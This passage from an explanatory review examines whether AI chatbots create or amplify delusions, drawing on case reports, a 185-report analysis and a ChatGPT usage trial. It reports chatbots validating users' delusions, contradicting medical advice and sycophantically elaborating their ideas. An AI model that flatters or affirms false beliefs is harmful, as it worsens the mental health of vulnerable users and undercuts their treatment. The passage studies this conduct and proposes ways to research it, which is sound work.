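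*Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use* (Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues, 2026) analysed a larger collection of cases, 185 reports that people had sent to the Human Line Project about themselves or someone they knew. Clinicians found clear descriptions of delusions in 102 reports, and in 50 of those the chatbot had validated the person's beliefs. Companionship was the most common reason for using the chatbot (20%), and emotional support accounted for another 18%.

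About a third of the reports mentioned a history of mental illness. That understates how common it was, because the form for relatives and friends did not ask about it. Among people reporting on themselves, the figure was 55%. Nobody verified the reports. Several studies of these episodes also recruited through the same support group, so their agreement is weaker evidence than if they had found participants independently.

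### Whether chatbots create delusions or amplify them

The simplest explanation is that chatbots create false beliefs in people who would otherwise have stayed well. Brooks is the best example, because he had no history of mental illness and the chatbot supplied much of the theory. The three Vanderbilt patients with new symptoms also fit this explanation. The timing is suggestive too, since most of the episodes that Morrin and colleagues could date began between April and September 2025. In April, OpenAI extended its chatbot's memory across conversations and released a GPT-4o update that it reversed within days for sycophancy. That brief update can't by itself explain episodes that began months later. More people were also using chatbots, and news coverage may have led more of them to report harm.

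Amplification fits more of the cases. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026) describes a man in his thirties who had become manic after taking drugs. His chatbot appeared to support his delusions and contradict medical advice. The drugs can explain why he became ill, but the chatbot may have made him harder to treat. *The Parallel Consultation*, a review of how psychiatric patients use chatbots, describes a proposed "amplification spiral" in which a chatbot adapts to a person's language and keeps elaborating on their ideas. The review adds that current evidence cannot establish that chatbots cause or worsen psychosis.

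In *Hallucinating with AI* (2025), the philosopher Lucy Osler uses the theory of distributed cognition to explain how amplification might work. The theory holds that thinking can be spread across people and their tools. Someone who relies on a diary to remember events, for example, does part of their remembering with the diary. A false entry would distort their memory, but the diary cannot agree with them. According to the University of Exeter's *Generative AI does not just hallucinate at us*, Osler argues that conversational AI is a tool for thinking and also seems to be a companion who shares the user's view of the world. A lonely person might find this apparent companionship especially persuasive, though this is a philosophical argument that Osler did not test.

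*Rethinking AI Psychosis* (2026), by researchers in Copenhagen and Exeter, objects to the term "AI psychosis" because psychosis is not a single thing. It separates epistemic drift, in which a person develops unusual beliefs, from "existential drift", a deeper change in their hold on the reality they share with others. On this view, existential drift may contribute to some psychoses but is not the same as schizophrenia. Asking someone to rate a claim from 0 to 100 could detect epistemic drift, but might miss existential drift, such as a growing sense that only the chatbot's world is real.

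The third explanation is that people turn to chatbots more because they are becoming unwell. *Chatbots, delusions, and treatment failure* (Palaniyappan and Krishnadas, 2026) describes a 19-year-old who already believed that online media were sending him coded messages. He began spending most evenings alone with a chatbot only after doctors had diagnosed psychosis and prescribed medicine. His chatbot use can't have caused the original illness, though it may have affected his recovery. People have also included new technology in their delusions for at least a century. In 1919 the psychoanalyst Viktor Tausk described patients who believed that a machine was controlling them, and no one attributes their illness to the machine.

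These explanations can all be true of the same person. A man who is becoming manic may sleep less and spend the extra hours with a chatbot, which then affirms his ideas and gives him a reason to stay up. Knowing whether the illness or the chatbot use came first would not show how much worse the chatbot made the illness.

### Following people over time

Separating these effects would require records that begin before anyone becomes ill. In 2025, researchers from OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology reported a four-week trial in which 981 people used ChatGPT. Those who used it more each day tended to be lonelier and more dependent on it at the end. The researchers randomly assigned the type of conversation but not the amount of use, so loneliness could have led people to use it more. The researchers also did not track false beliefs.

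No published study seems to have recorded users' mood, sleep, beliefs and conversations from before such an episode until after it. Psychosis is rare enough that a study of 10,000 typical users might capture only a handful of cases. It would be more practical to follow people who are at high risk of psychosis or recently bereaved, and ask them every week about their beliefs and sleep. If their beliefs changed after long conversations but before their sleep worsened, that would suggest the chatbot contributed. To test whether the chatbot's agreement was responsible, researchers could randomly give some participants a version that questions doubtful ideas more often. This would be easier to justify than giving anyone a version that encourages such ideas.
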